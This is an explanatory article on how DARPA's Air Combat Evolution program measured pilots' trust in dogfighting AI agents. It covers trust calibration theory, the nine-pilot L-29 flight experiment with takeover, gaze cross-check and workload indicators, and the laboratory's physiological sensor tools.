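# How DARPA's Air Combat Evolution Program Measured Pilots' Trust in Autonomy

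## What the Air Combat Evolution program was and what it meant by trust

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky, long-range technology for the US Department of Defense. Starting in 2019, ACE contractors wrote software to fly fighter aircraft in dogfights. Researchers also tried to measure how much the pilots who would one day sit in the cockpit while the software flew trusted it. They studied when pilots took back the controls, where they looked, how their bodies responded to strain and how they rated the software.

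A dogfight is air combat within visual range, in which two or more fighters turn, climb and dive until one reaches a position from which it can shoot. DARPA and its contractors use "the agent" and "the autonomy" interchangeably for the software that decides how the aircraft manoeuvres.

### Why DARPA chose the dogfight

DARPA chose dogfighting for the program, although it conceded in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the statement that launched the program, that dogfights should be rare in future. It based the choice on how air forces train people. New fighter pilots learn to take off, navigate and land, and then go straight on to aerial combat manoeuvres, because the dogfight is a hard test in which a pilot's performance and trust both develop. DARPA wanted the AI agents to go through something similar, starting with simple one-against-one fights while fighter instructors watched closely.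 Lt. Col. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who then managed the program, said the scenarios would become harder and more realistic only after human pilots were confident that the algorithms could handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors".

There was also an engineering argument for using dogfights. A dogfight is highly nonlinear (a small difference in one turn can decide the fight), but its objective is clear, its outcome is measurable, and physics limits what either aircraft can do. The measurable outcome also matters for the trust research, because researchers need a record of how well the autonomy performs to judge whether a pilot trusts it too much.

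DARPA's call for proposals a month later, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), presented dogfighting as a task that would require pilots to trust a more advanced kind of machine. Operators generally trust automation that rests on simple physics, such as an autopilot that holds an altitude. An agent in a dogfight has to respond to an opponent who is trying to beat it, so a pilot will find its next move much harder to predict.

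Before the main program got under way, DARPA ran a contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether software could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how eight teams entered agents, which fought first against opponents written by the organisers and later against each other. In August 2020 the champion agent fought an F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The agent won 5–0, according to *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021). The fight took place in a simulator, with nobody sitting in the agent's aircraft, so it did not test whether a pilot would ride along, let the agent fly and get on with other work.

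### The pilot as mission commander

DARPA's public page for the program, *ACE*, describes a future pilot who directs several uncrewed aircraft from inside a crewed one. The pilot still decides the overall strategy of the engagement, which targets matter most and which weapon suits them, while the autonomy handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. Javorsek described the same change by quoting the 2018 Unmanned Systems Roadmap, "from operator towards mission manager", though DARPA usually wrote "mission commander". Both terms reflected a broader DARPA idea, "mosaic warfare", in which commanders combine a few expensive crewed aircraft with many cheaper uncrewed ones and rearrange them as needed.

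In this plan the autonomy flies the pilot's own aircraft as well as the drones, so the pilot is aboard if the agent loses the fight.

The plan also works only if the pilot mostly stops watching the agent. Even if the agent wins, a pilot who has to supervise it constantly has no time to command anything. DARPA therefore required that the pilot be able to trust the autonomy with a dogfight before the program moved on to engagements beyond visual range.

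### The four technical areas, and who worked on trust

DARPA split the program into four technical areas (TAs), which The Washington Times (2020) set out in a line each. With the contractors added, they were:

- TA1 developed the dogfighting algorithms. DARPA (2020) named Boeing, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems and physicsAI as the developers.
- TA2 was to build pilots' trust in what those algorithms did.
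- TA3 scaled the algorithms up from single fights to exercises with large forces. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works won a contract of $10.6 million, and Shephard Media's *Dynetics secures DARPA Air Combat Evolution Phase 1* put the Dynetics contract at $12.3 million.
- TA4 was to integrate the algorithms into full-scale aircraft and run the live flight experiments.

DARPA planned to hire a single contractor for TA2 and chose SoarTech, a company that makes autonomous systems and interfaces for the military. SoarTech named its project ACE-TRUST, where TRUST stands for "Trust and Reliability in User-System Teaming". SoarTech had to model trust, analyse the trust data from simulators and aircraft, and design cockpit interfaces, the displays and sounds through which a pilot learns how the autonomy is doing. Modelling trust meant finding a rule for estimating how much a pilot trusts the autonomy from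 observations of the pilot. SoarTech said it would measure trust from the pilot's interactions and physiological data, compare it with what the autonomy could do, and then work to make the two match.

*Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022), a set of SoarTech conference slides, describes these duties as a loop that runs during the fight. The system continuously estimates the pilot's trust and the autonomy's performance, computes the mismatch, and changes the interface in response. Taylor acknowledges that the performance estimate depended on algorithm developers at other companies. SoarTech needed them to supply reliable information about the state of the fight and the agent's prospects, and their agents did not all produce equivalent data.

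Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory supported SoarTech. Collins staff co-wrote the paper on the program's main published flight experiment with Iowa's Patrick Highland and Thomas Schnell. Schnell, an industrial engineering professor, directs the Iowa laboratory. Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat* describes the aim of the laboratory's project as finding out whether pilots trust the AI or take the controls away from it. The laboratory mainly contributed two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that record a pilot's bodily responses, equipment that few universities own. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* reported that a human safety pilot in these jets made the control inputs that an AI called for. The "autonomy"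 that the other pilot experienced was therefore simulated.

The Air Force Test Pilot School, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, supplied test pilots for the L-29 flights. In late January 2023 it also hosted the Trust Capstone, a simulator event "to gauge pilot-agent alignment" (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, one of the school's instructor research projects, "Have Fortitude", used an Iowa L-29 to work on trust in autonomy during a thirty-day deployment to Edwards.

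The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), in Maryland, had the widest role. It had built the simulation for the AlphaDogfight Trials and programmed the opponents that the teams trained against. APL says that in ACE itself it extended that simulation, served as technical adviser on trust assessment, and coordinated the work between DARPA and nine contractors.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the two ways to go wrong

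SoarTech took its definition of trust from the standard review in the field, *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The review defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could be harmed. Both conditions apply to a pilot who hands over the controls in a real dogfight.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude and separate it from reliance, which is a behaviour. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Other factors can interfere at each step. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on or decide that doing so isn't worth the effort. Workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill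 also affect reliance. They argue that if researchers defined trust as behaviour, they would confuse its effect with the effects of these other factors.

An autonomous system's trustworthiness is how well it performs in a given situation. Taylor distinguishes the performance a user perceives from actual performance, and only actual performance shows whether a pilot's trust is right. Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is over-trust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust, which ACE calls under-trust.

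Each mismatch can lead to an error in use. The names for these errors, misuse and disuse, come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper *Humans and Automation*, which used misuse to mean over-reliance on automation. For ACE, Taylor defines misuse as deferring to the autonomy when one should not, and disuse as failing to use it when one should.

As an example of misuse, suppose the agent turns in a way that lets the opponent get behind the aircraft. The pilot could still break out of the turn, but is busy assigning targets to drones, assumes that the agent has a plan, and leaves it on. For disuse, suppose the agent is winning and pulls into a hard turn that the pilot would not have chosen. The pilot takes the stick, loses the firing position and stops directing the drones. Lee and See cite a real case of misuse, in which the crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual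 control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash.

"Should" in these definitions needs a standard. Taylor takes one from two researchers on human-AI collaboration, Okamura and Yamada, who use three probabilities:

- P_auto is the probability that the agent succeeds at the task.
- P_man is the probability that the user succeeds by hand.
- P_trust is the user's own estimate of P_auto, and stands for trust.

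Over-trust then means P_trust > P_man > P_auto, where the user wrongly thinks the agent is better at the task. Under-trust means P_trust < P_man < P_auto, where the user wrongly thinks he or she is better. In a made-up example, a pilot would win from the present position 60 percent of the time. If the agent would win 40 percent of the time but the pilot believes it would win 80 percent, the pilot over-trusts it. If the agent would win 80 percent of the time but the pilot believes it would win 40 percent, the pilot under-trusts it.

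This standard is more forgiving than Lee and See's. If the agent would win 70 percent of the time and the pilot believes it would win 90 percent, Lee and See's standard counts this as over-trust, because trust exceeds capability. Under the three-probability rule there is no error, because the agent is the better choice and the pilot leaves it on. Both readings are defensible. The looser one focuses on mistakes that change who flies the aircraft, while the stricter one also covers harmless errors that could become dangerous, as this one would if the agent's chances fell to 50 percent in the next turn and the pilot's belief stayed at 90.

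That example illustrates what Lee and See call temporal specificity, the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do. They also describe functional specificity, where a person trusts one function of a system more than another (in a dogfight, perhaps the agent's attacking more than its defending), and resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Pilots need a high degree of all three in a dogfight. A pilot whose opinion of the agent is accurate on average can still be wrong about it during the turn that decides the fight.

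### Measure, calibrate, increase, predict

DARPA promised four quite different things with respect to trust. According to its 2019 announcement, quoted in Defense One's *US Military Testing Whether Human Pilots Can Trust Robot Wingmen*, ACE would "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict human trust in combat autonomy performance".

Measuring trust means putting a value on a pilot's trust at a given moment, which requires information only about the pilot. Calibrating trust also requires knowing how good the autonomy is, in order to tell whether the pilot's trust is too high or too low. The program's results reflected this difference. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reported possible indicators of trust from live flight, but left distinguishing appropriate trust from over-trust and under-trust to future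 work.

Predicting trust would give a commander or a cockpit system advance notice of whether a given pilot will leave the autonomy on. Parasuraman and Riley had cautioned two decades earlier that such predictions are difficult. Trust, mental workload and risk can all influence whether people use automation, but these factors interact, and individuals differ widely.

Increasing trust is the only one of the four with a fixed direction. It also calibrates trust when a pilot under-trusts a good agent, but it conflicts with calibration when a pilot over-trusts a poor one. The earlier pilot, for example, would win 60 percent of the time and believes the agent would win 80 percent, when it actually wins 40. Raising that pilot's trust makes the error worse. Calibrating it means lowering the pilot's estimate of the agent below 60 percent, so that the pilot takes over. Taylor calls this counterintuitive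 but says that, to calibrate trust, the system must sometimes tell the user to trust it less.

DARPA's wording leaned towards raising trust. Its program page opens with the aim "to increase trust in combat autonomy" and mentions calibration later. SoarTech repeats that aim for the program as a whole, but describes its own task as measuring, assessing and calibrating trust. The two aims are compatible if DARPA expected the agents to become very good, because pilots' trust would then usually start out too low and calibrating it would mostly mean raising it. Javorsek's rule about harder scenarios fits this reading, since it has pilots gain confidence in behaviour that the agent has already shown it can handle. But an agent that is good over a whole series of fights could still perform badly in one of them, so a fall in the number of takeovers proves little by itself. Pilots might have learned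 to leave a good agent alone, or they might have stopped noticing a bad one.

### The dual operational task

If trust is an attitude, nobody can observe it directly, so ACE's researchers needed a situation in which trust would affect something they could record. They based it on the future DARPA had in mind, in which the pilot commands a mission while the autonomy fights. The program called this design the dual operational task.

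1. The autonomy flies the dogfight. The evaluation pilot, whose trust is the subject of the study, can take control at any time. A separate safety pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. Meanwhile the evaluation pilot has a second job, the mission commander task, which is simulated battle management. Some papers call it the mission manager task.
3. The two jobs are equally important. The pilot may not treat the dogfight as background noise, or the mission as something to do in spare moments.
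4. The pilot cannot give full attention to both. A look outside at the opponent, or at a display that shows what the autonomy is doing, takes time from the mission task. Work on the mission task takes time from monitoring the fight.
5. Researchers record how the pilot divides that attention. Highland and colleagues recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the mission task, and they used disengagements, the occasions on which a pilot switched the autonomy off or took control from it.
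6. From the division of attention they infer trust. A pilot who gets on with the mission and seldom checks the dogfight presumably trusts the autonomy with it. A pilot who keeps looking back trusts it less. A pilot who takes over has, for the moment, stopped relying on it altogether.

Step 6 depends on the dogfight and the mission being equally important, as set out in step 3. If the dogfight mattered more, a pilot might watch it constantly just to follow orders. If the mission mattered more, a pilot might ignore the dogfight for the same reason, even while quite nervous about it. When the two jobs are equally important, the instructions don't determine where the pilot should look, so the pilot has to decide.

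The competition in step 4 is needed for a similar reason. A pilot with nothing else to do will probably watch the agent, whatever he or she thinks of it. A decision not to check is therefore strong evidence of trust only if checking would take attention away from other work. The mission task provides that work, and it also makes the test resemble the job for which DARPA wanted pilots to trust the agent.

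Taking over from the autonomy, though, should be easy. By Lee and See's reasoning, a pilot who has lost trust might leave the autonomy on because switching it off is awkward, and would then be recorded as trusting it. DARPA planned for this in hardware when it moved towards full-scale fighters. In *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022), solicitation HR001122S0015, it asked industry to modify two F-16D jets for autonomous dogfighting and trust research. The modifications had to provide for a paddle that disconnects the autonomy, safety pilot overrides, and interfaces designed by other ACE contractors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)*.

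The inference depends on the assumption that when two equally important tasks compete, differences in how a pilot splits attention between them come from differences in how far the pilot trusts the autonomy. Other things could also draw a pilot's eyes towards the fight or away from it, such as a sudden burst of mission work, fatigue, or curiosity about what the agent will do next. For the inference to hold, these must stay roughly constant or matter little compared with trust. In Lee and See's terms, the researchers observe behaviour and infer the attitude that helped to produce it.

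## The nine-pilot flight experiment on takeovers, gaze and task sharing

By March 2021, the program was flying test pilots in the University of Iowa's jets to study their trust in ACE's agents, according to Corridor Business Journal. No ACE agent controlled a full-sized aircraft until December 2022, when DARPA put its agents into a modified F-16. The university's Operator Performance Laboratory therefore simulated autonomy. A human pilot flew the jet as the agent directed, while a second pilot, whose trust the researchers were studying, experienced the flight as if the software were in control.

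### Flying an agent by hand

The laboratory's L-29 Delfins are two-seat jet trainers from Czechoslovakia. The University of Iowa College of Engineering (2026) calls the type rugged and adaptable enough to mimic other aircraft, such as the F-16. The jets are nearly sixty years old, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner to prepare* (Kohler, 2024), but they carry advanced displays, experimental datalinks and onboard sensors.

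On the trust flights the safety pilot sat in the front seat, The War Zone reported, which left the back seat for the evaluation pilot. A manoeuvre then went through these steps:

1. The agent chose a manoeuvre.
2. The safety pilot received that choice as an instruction.
3. The safety pilot moved the controls to carry it out.
4. The evaluation pilot felt the jet turn without having touched anything.
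5. The evaluation pilot carried on with the mission task, looked up to check on the fight, or took over.

Leonida (2021), in *Automating Flight Control*, gave the same account. No public description of the flights explains what form the instructions took. In a separate project, sponsored by Lockheed Martin, the laboratory's pilots flew L-29s by following heading, altitude and speed cues from AI agents, according to the trade publication Defense and Munitions. Such cues can direct an aircraft to a point in the sky, but a dogfight would probably need faster, more precise ones because the correct turn can change within a second.

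The evaluation pilot could probably feel the controls moving. A university writer who rode in one of the L-29s described the stick moving between the knees and the rudder pedals sliding past the boots. To someone in the back seat, such movements could as easily come from software as from the person in front.

Researchers call this a "Wizard of Oz" design, after the man behind the curtain who works the wizard's machinery. In many such studies, the participants believe that the machine is real. The Iowa team hasn't made public what it told its evaluation pilots about who was moving the controls. This affects how to interpret the data, because a pilot who knew that the safety pilot was moving them, and who kept working calmly through a violent turn, might have been relying on the safety pilot's flying as much as on the agent's decisions.

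The safety pilot also removed some of the danger. Patrick Highland, an Air Force officer and first author of the paper on the nine-pilot experiment, told an audience that once combat autonomy is on and a fight begins, the pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm". Highland was describing a future job, whereas in the L-29 a trained safety pilot held the stick and was responsible for the flight's safety. Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person could be harmed. The evaluation pilots faced the ordinary risks of hard manoeuvring in an old jet, but their lives depended on the agent much less than a future combat pilot's would.

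Relaying the agent's decisions through a safety pilot also changes the behavior that the evaluation pilot sees. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, a set of slides for an aviation audience, Javorsek (2022) credited the AlphaDogfight champion's 5–0 win to superior aiming as well as superior decisions. A safety pilot can carry out a decision to turn left and climb, but fine aiming is much harder to copy by hand. Taylor also noted that the program's agents reassessed the fight constantly, with many results arriving in under a second. The evaluation pilots were therefore probably judging the agent's tactics as a good human pilot would fly them.

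With a person between the agent and the controls, the Iowa team could study trust in real flight before the developers had dealt with the difficulty of moving AI from simulation into the real world. In a DARPA news release of March 2021, which The War Zone quoted, Javorsek said that earlier efforts to do this had been "brittle", because some of the software relied too heavily on quirks of the simulation. More generally, the Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) notes that US rules heavily restrict truly uncrewed flights, and that a human in the cockpit can speed up some kinds of testing and adds a margin of safety.

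Javorsek's slides include helmet-mounted eye tracking among the sensors aboard, and Leonida reported that DARPA wanted to record the direction of the pilot's head as well as the eyes. A tracker on the helmet turns with the head, so it can follow the eyes when a pilot looks over one shoulder at an opponent, which a camera fixed to the instrument panel could not do. Taylor also lists heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. He is describing ACE's approach to measuring trust in general, so every L-29 flight may not have recorded all of these signals.

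### L-29 or L-39

The War Zone and Leonida in 2021, DARPA in 2023 and Kohler in 2024 all identify the aircraft in the trust flights as the L-29. No public account says those flights used the L-39, the other Czechoslovak trainer mentioned in coverage of ACE. The Operator Performance Laboratory announced its part in the work in *OPL helps DARPA capture 'trust data' for new AI dogfighting* (2021), and the equipment pages on its website list L-29 jets but no L-39.

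The L-39 Albatros was instead meant for live dogfights, with an agent flying the aircraft. The flight-test company Calspan was modifying one in 2021, and DARPA had scheduled the dogfights for late 2023 and 2024. In September 2022 Javorsek still listed two L-39s as aircraft that ACE "will add". By February 2023 the agents had flown in the X-62A, a modified F-16, and DARPA was planning its next trust flights in that aircraft.

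Highland and colleagues do not name the aircraft in their abstract, but it seems safe to infer that it was an L-29 from the laboratory that ran the experiment and every description of its ACE flights. The same inference seems safe for a later experiment, partly funded through an ACE contract, which Smith and Schnell (2026) reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*. It involved live combat manoeuvres with agents that were again only "simulated to be in control". Their abstract names no aircraft either, but Kyle Smith, an Air Force test pilot who was then a doctoral student at Iowa, had taken part in the laboratory's deployment of two L-29s to Edwards Air Force Base in 2024.

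### Nine pilots, nine vignettes

Highland and colleagues asked whether it was possible to measure objective indicators of a pilot's trust, and compute them in real time, while the pilot's aircraft was fighting another. Earlier studies had looked at simulated ground combat and civil aviation, and mostly used ratings that researchers analysed afterwards. That is too late for a cockpit system that has to respond during the fight.

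Nine evaluation pilots took part in the experiment, which consisted of nine live-flight vignettes. These were short scenarios that the researchers chose to resemble real operations. In each one, the pilot worked on the mission manager task while monitoring the agent in the dogfight.

From the recordings of these flights the researchers derived three potential indicators of trust:

- disengagement of the autonomy
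- the cross-check ratio, a gaze measure of how much the pilot monitors the autonomy
- mental workload, estimated in real time.

"Potential" is the paper's own word. The public abstract contains no formulas or test results, so readers without the full paper can judge what kind of evidence each indicator provides but not how strong that evidence was.

If every pilot flew every vignette, the experiment still produced 81 pilot-and-vignette combinations, and the researchers could compare each pilot's behaviour across different situations. One pilot may habitually look outside every few seconds, whether a person or software is flying, so comparing that pilot with a colleague who looks outside less often would reveal little about trust. A change in the same pilot's behaviour from one vignette to the next is more informative.

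The experiment had only nine pilots, and they were not typical. The Air Force Test Pilot School funded the research and supplied the evaluation pilots, whom the paper's acknowledgements describe as future leaders in flight test. Test pilots look for faults in aircraft, so they may have watched the agent more closely than squadron pilots would. But they are also used to flying with experimental equipment and a safety pilot, which may have made them more relaxed about the agent. The experiment had no comparison group of ordinary fighter pilots, so it couldn't test either possibility.

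### What a takeover reveals

Of the three indicators, disengagement is the most direct measure of reliance. The pilot relies on the autonomy to some degree while it is on and stops relying on it when taking over, and the researchers know the second this happens. They can record a takeover without a formula, but they must decide what counts as one. In an L-29 with a safety pilot in front, a pilot might announce a takeover, pull the stick or press a switch. The abstract does not specify how pilots took over.

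A pilot who takes over gives up whatever advantage the agent had and leaves the mission task to fly, so the pilot has presumably judged that things will go badly otherwise. A pilot gives up so little by glancing that a glance doesn't support the same conclusion.

Takeovers may happen too rarely to be a useful measure of trust. When AI agents later flew the X-62A in live dogfights, the test pilots aboard never had to use the switch that disengages the AI, according to Edwards Air Force Base. They were safety pilots on flights that tested the software, so their record doesn't measure their trust in it. But if nobody took over in a trust experiment either, every pilot would get the same score, including one who was nervous throughout.

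Nine vignettes can reveal little about one pilot, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a wary pilot has a one-in-five chance of taking over in any vignette, a trusting pilot has a one-in-twenty chance, and the vignettes don't affect each other. The trusting pilot would get through all nine without a takeover 63 percent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself nine times), compared with 13 percent for the wary pilot. A record with no takeovers is therefore weak evidence of which kind of pilot was flying, even though the wary pilot is four times as likely to take over in any vignette. If all nine pilots were trusting, the whole experiment would yield about four takeovers.

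More flights would help. The self-driving car industry has millions of miles of test driving, and Javorsek's slides describe how car companies summarize their testing with a single figure, miles per disengagement. Leonida reported that DARPA was looking at this figure for ACE. The figure covers a whole test program and reflects software quality as well as drivers' attitudes, so it can't replace a measure of what one pilot thinks of the agent during one fight.

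A takeover also removes some of the evidence needed to interpret it, because nobody sees what the agent would have done. Suppose the opponent is closing in and the pilot takes the controls, turns hard and survives. The agent may have been about to lose, or it may have been about to make the same turn. In a simulator, researchers could restore the position and let the agent continue, but they can't do that with an aircraft in flight.

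### How a cross-check ratio works

Pilots cross-check their instruments by looking from one to another, so that an error on one shows up against the rest. Highland and colleagues extended the term to checking on the autonomy. A higher cross-check ratio means that a larger share of the pilot's gaze goes to checking on the agent, and presumably that the pilot trusts it less to manage alone.

Leonida said that a pilot who often looks out of the window is checking on the autonomy and spending less time on the battle management task.

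The simplest ratio that fits this description is

cross-check ratio = time spent looking at the fight or at the agent's display ÷ total time.

This is an illustration, and the formula in the paper may differ from it. Take an invented vignette that lasts 120 seconds, in which the eye tracker records the following:

- 24 seconds looking outside at the opponent
- 12 seconds looking at a display of what the agent is doing
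- 78 seconds looking at the mission display
- 6 seconds looking elsewhere, or with the eyes lost to the tracker.

The pilot has spent 24 + 12 = 36 seconds checking on the autonomy, so the ratio is 36 ÷ 120 = 0.30.

Other formulas are equally reasonable but give different values from the same gaze data. Leaving out the six seconds of other or missing data gives 36 ÷ 114, or 0.32. Dividing by the time on the mission display, to compare the two jobs directly, gives 36 ÷ 78, or 0.46. With a warning threshold of 0.4, this pilot would cause concern only under the last of these formulas. Anyone who wants to use a cross-check ratio in another aircraft therefore needs to know how the original was calculated.

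The time over which the ratio is computed matters more. Suppose the pilot checks on the autonomy for 18 of the first 90 seconds, then the opponent gains the advantage and the pilot checks for 18 of the last 30. The ratio for the whole vignette is still 0.30, but it is 0.20 for the first 90 seconds and 0.60 for the last 30. A cockpit system that computed the ratio over the latest 30 seconds would detect the change, while one that averaged from the start would mostly miss it. With a very short window, however, a single long look outside can send the ratio from near zero to near one. Unlike a questionnaire after landing, a real-time measure needs some compromise between long and short windows.

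The number of looks can matter as well as their total length. Two pilots who each spend 36 of the 120 seconds watching the fight have the same ratio, even if one looks up 24 times for 1.5 seconds and the other looks up nine times for four seconds. On average, the first pilot leaves the agent unwatched for about 3.5 seconds at a stretch and the second for more than nine, during which a fast opponent can change the fight completely. The second pilot may trust the agent more, but the ratio does not measure that difference.

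The calculation has to exclude time after a takeover, because a pilot who is flying a dogfight must spend much of the time looking outside. Suppose a pilot checks for 16 of the first 80 seconds, a ratio of 0.20, then disengages the autonomy and looks outside for the next 40 seconds. Counting those 40 seconds would raise the ratio to 56 ÷ 120, or 0.47, even though the pilot was no longer checking the agent, which had stopped flying.

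Gaze has a great advantage over takeovers as a measure because the eye tracker produces data every second of every vignette. It can therefore register small changes even in a pilot who never comes close to switching the autonomy off. The paper cites earlier studies of automated driving that used gaze to measure drivers' trust.

Gaze has no fixed meaning. A fighter pilot who trusts the agent completely may still watch a dogfight out of professional interest. Schnell's later work treats gaze more cautiously, or at least labels it differently. Smith and Schnell list eye gaze, head position and trust as separate measurements, and describe their aim as calibrating attention and affecting trust. On that view, gaze primarily shows where a pilot's attention is going, and doesn't by itself establish whether trust is the reason.

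### Workload and the mission task

The third indicator is mental workload, which software estimates during the flight from the pilot's bodily signals. Monitoring the agent takes effort, and a pilot who doesn't trust it with the dogfight tries to do that on top of another demanding job. If everything else stayed the same, less trust should therefore mean more workload.

Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis that Schnell supervised, investigated which features of the fight and the cockpit affect a pilot's workload while an AI flies. The possible factors included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions, the number of tasks the pilot has and the information on the displays. In a dogfight, each of these can change from moment to moment while the pilot's opinion of the AI stays the same.

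So workload is probably easier to interpret alongside gaze than alone. If a pilot's workload and cross-check ratio both jump, the pilot may be worried about the agent. If workload jumps but the ratio falls, it's more likely that the mission task has become harder and drawn the pilot's eyes inside. The pilot might then be too busy to watch the agent, and a system that measured only gaze would wrongly record this as growing trust.

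The researchers also recorded how well each pilot did on the mission manager task, although the abstract does not count this among the three indicators. This measure could help check the gaze data. An eye tracker can show that a pilot looked at the mission display for 78 seconds, but not whether the pilot was working on the task. A pilot could stare at the display while focusing on the jet's turns and wondering what the agent was doing. If mission performance was also good, the pilot was almost certainly attending to the mission. Poor performance is harder to interpret, since the pilot might have been distracted by the fight, new to the task or unwell after several hard turns.

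A cross-check ratio of 0.50 looks less like distrust if the pilot still completes the mission task as well as anyone. The pilot may have had time to spare and spent it watching the fight, in which case the two jobs did not compete as the dual operational task requires. A harder mission task would be a better test for such a pilot.

### Checking the indicators against the pilots' own ratings

Highland and colleagues compared what pilots did with what they reported about their trust, and write that these "traditional subjective trust measures" validated the three indicators. The result is encouraging and is the paper's strongest support for treating takeovers, gaze and workload as signs of trust. The abstract does not name the questionnaires or give the size of any correlation.

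The paper's references give some clues about the analysis, but they don't establish which test the team applied to which indicator or what the results were. They include explanations of the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by ranking their values, and the chi-square test, which compares counts. They also include a study comparing Wilcoxon's rank-sum test with the more familiar *t*-test when data do not follow a bell curve, and a method for comparing paired proportions when some data are missing. Tools like these suit a small experiment with uneven data.

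With so few pilots, the size of the correlations would matter a great deal. Suppose the researchers had averaged each pilot's cross-check ratio and trust rating, and had found a correlation of –0.7 across the nine. (Correlations run from –1 to 1, and a negative one here would mean that pilots who checked more reported less trust.) That would be a strong result in most fields, but with nine people the usual 95 percent confidence interval would run from about –0.93 to –0.07, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or nearly absent. Using all 81 combinations would narrow the interval, but not as much as 81 independent results would, because each pilot contributed nine of them.

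The indicators are also meant to follow trust from moment to moment, but the ratings most likely covered a whole vignette or flight, because a pilot can't fill in a questionnaire in the middle of a hard turn. In the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.20 for 90 seconds and 0.60 for the last 30, a rating at the end might agree with the average of 0.30, but it could not confirm that the pilot's trust fell at second 90. Agreement with questionnaires is therefore evidence that the indicators follow trust in general, but much weaker evidence that they follow it second by second, which is what Highland and colleagues claim as a first.

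When gaze and questionnaire ratings disagree, the ratings could also be wrong. A test pilot may not want to admit being nervous, or may have been too busy with the mission task to notice looking up 24 times. Highland and colleagues wanted objective measures partly because earlier research had relied so heavily on ratings, but ratings were also the best standard available for checking the new measures.

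### Sorting trust into right and wrong

As Highland and colleagues acknowledge, their indicators do not yet sort a pilot's trust into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust. All three are records of the pilot, and the sorting also requires the agent's actual chance of success and the pilot's own chance by hand. Depending on which chance is better, the same behaviour falls into different categories:

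| What the pilot does | The agent has the better chance | The pilot has the better chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the agent on and seldom checks | Appropriate trust | Over-trust |
| Takes over | Under-trust | Appropriate takeover |

Eye trackers could record the same cross-check ratio, 0.10, for two pilots in different situations. One might be getting on with the mission, as DARPA hoped, while the agent is about to win. The other might not have noticed that the agent is putting them in danger by turning into the opponent's line of fire.

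Takeovers have the same limitation. Each appears in the data as a single disengagement, whether the pilot took the controls from a winning agent or a losing one.

The outcome of a single vignette is too little evidence to judge whether a pilot was right to leave the agent on. An agent that wins 80 percent of the time from a given position still loses one fight in five, and a pilot who left it on during that fight did nothing wrong. To estimate the chances, researchers could load the position from the flight recording into a simulator, then have the agent and the pilot each fly on from there many times. They would have to repeat this for every moment that interested them. The simulations would also measure the agent flying by itself, whereas the evaluation pilots had watched a safety pilot carry out its decisions.

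Such an analysis would come after the flight. To classify trust during a fight, a cockpit system would need a running estimate of the agent's chances, which SoarTech wanted for its calibration loop. Taylor reported in June 2022 that this estimate was "challenging to compute" and had to be reliable to be useful.

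## Inferring trust from heart signals and workload

Mental workload takes the most interpretation of the three indicators in the nine-pilot flight experiment. Researchers can time a takeover and measure a glance, but they have to estimate workload from bodily signals, mainly the heartbeat. They then treat that estimate as a clue to trust. This requires two inferences, from the signal to workload and from workload to trust, and each needs its own evidence.

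### The Cognitive Assessment Tool Set

The Iowa laboratory makes its estimates with a set of sensors and software called the Cognitive Assessment Tool Set (CATS), which predates ACE. *Neurophysiological workload assessment in flight* (Schnell, Keller and Poolman, 2008) describes an early version. The team had by then tried sensors including a dense array of scalp electrodes and a blood-oxygen meter. *Innovative Team of the Quarter explores pilot workload* (Mensen, 2018) reports that the laboratory later helped a workload team at Edwards Air Force Base, whose pilots wore sensors for heart rate, brain waves, eye movement, skin conductance and wrist movement.

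By 2020 most of the equipment fitted on the pilot. According to the Operator Performance Lab's *CATS in a Nutshell* (2020), a small computer and a signal amplifier, each about the size of a pack of cigarettes, sit in the pouches of a vest. Wires run from them to the sensors through a hole in the flight suit. The amplifier can receive signals from the heart, muscles, brain and eyes, and measurements of breathing, skin conductance and body temperature. The aircraft sends its own data to the same computer by Wi-Fi. CATS stores all the data by time, so researchers can match a heartbeat to the turn the jet was making.

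The CATS software can calculate how smoothly a pilot moves the controls, which the laboratory says relates strongly to stress and overload. This measure would not have worked on ACE's trust flights, because the safety pilot was moving the controls rather than the pilot whose trust was being measured.

Highland and colleagues probably estimated workload with CATS, since they cite its user manual, but their public abstract doesn't specify which bodily signals they used. CATS is a general tool for assessing mental performance. The Operator Performance Lab's customer brochure, *CATS* (2021), lists uses from race-car driving to high-risk surgery. It also lists testing whether battle managers can handle several tasks at once, which is close to ACE's mission commander task, but it doesn't list measuring trust.

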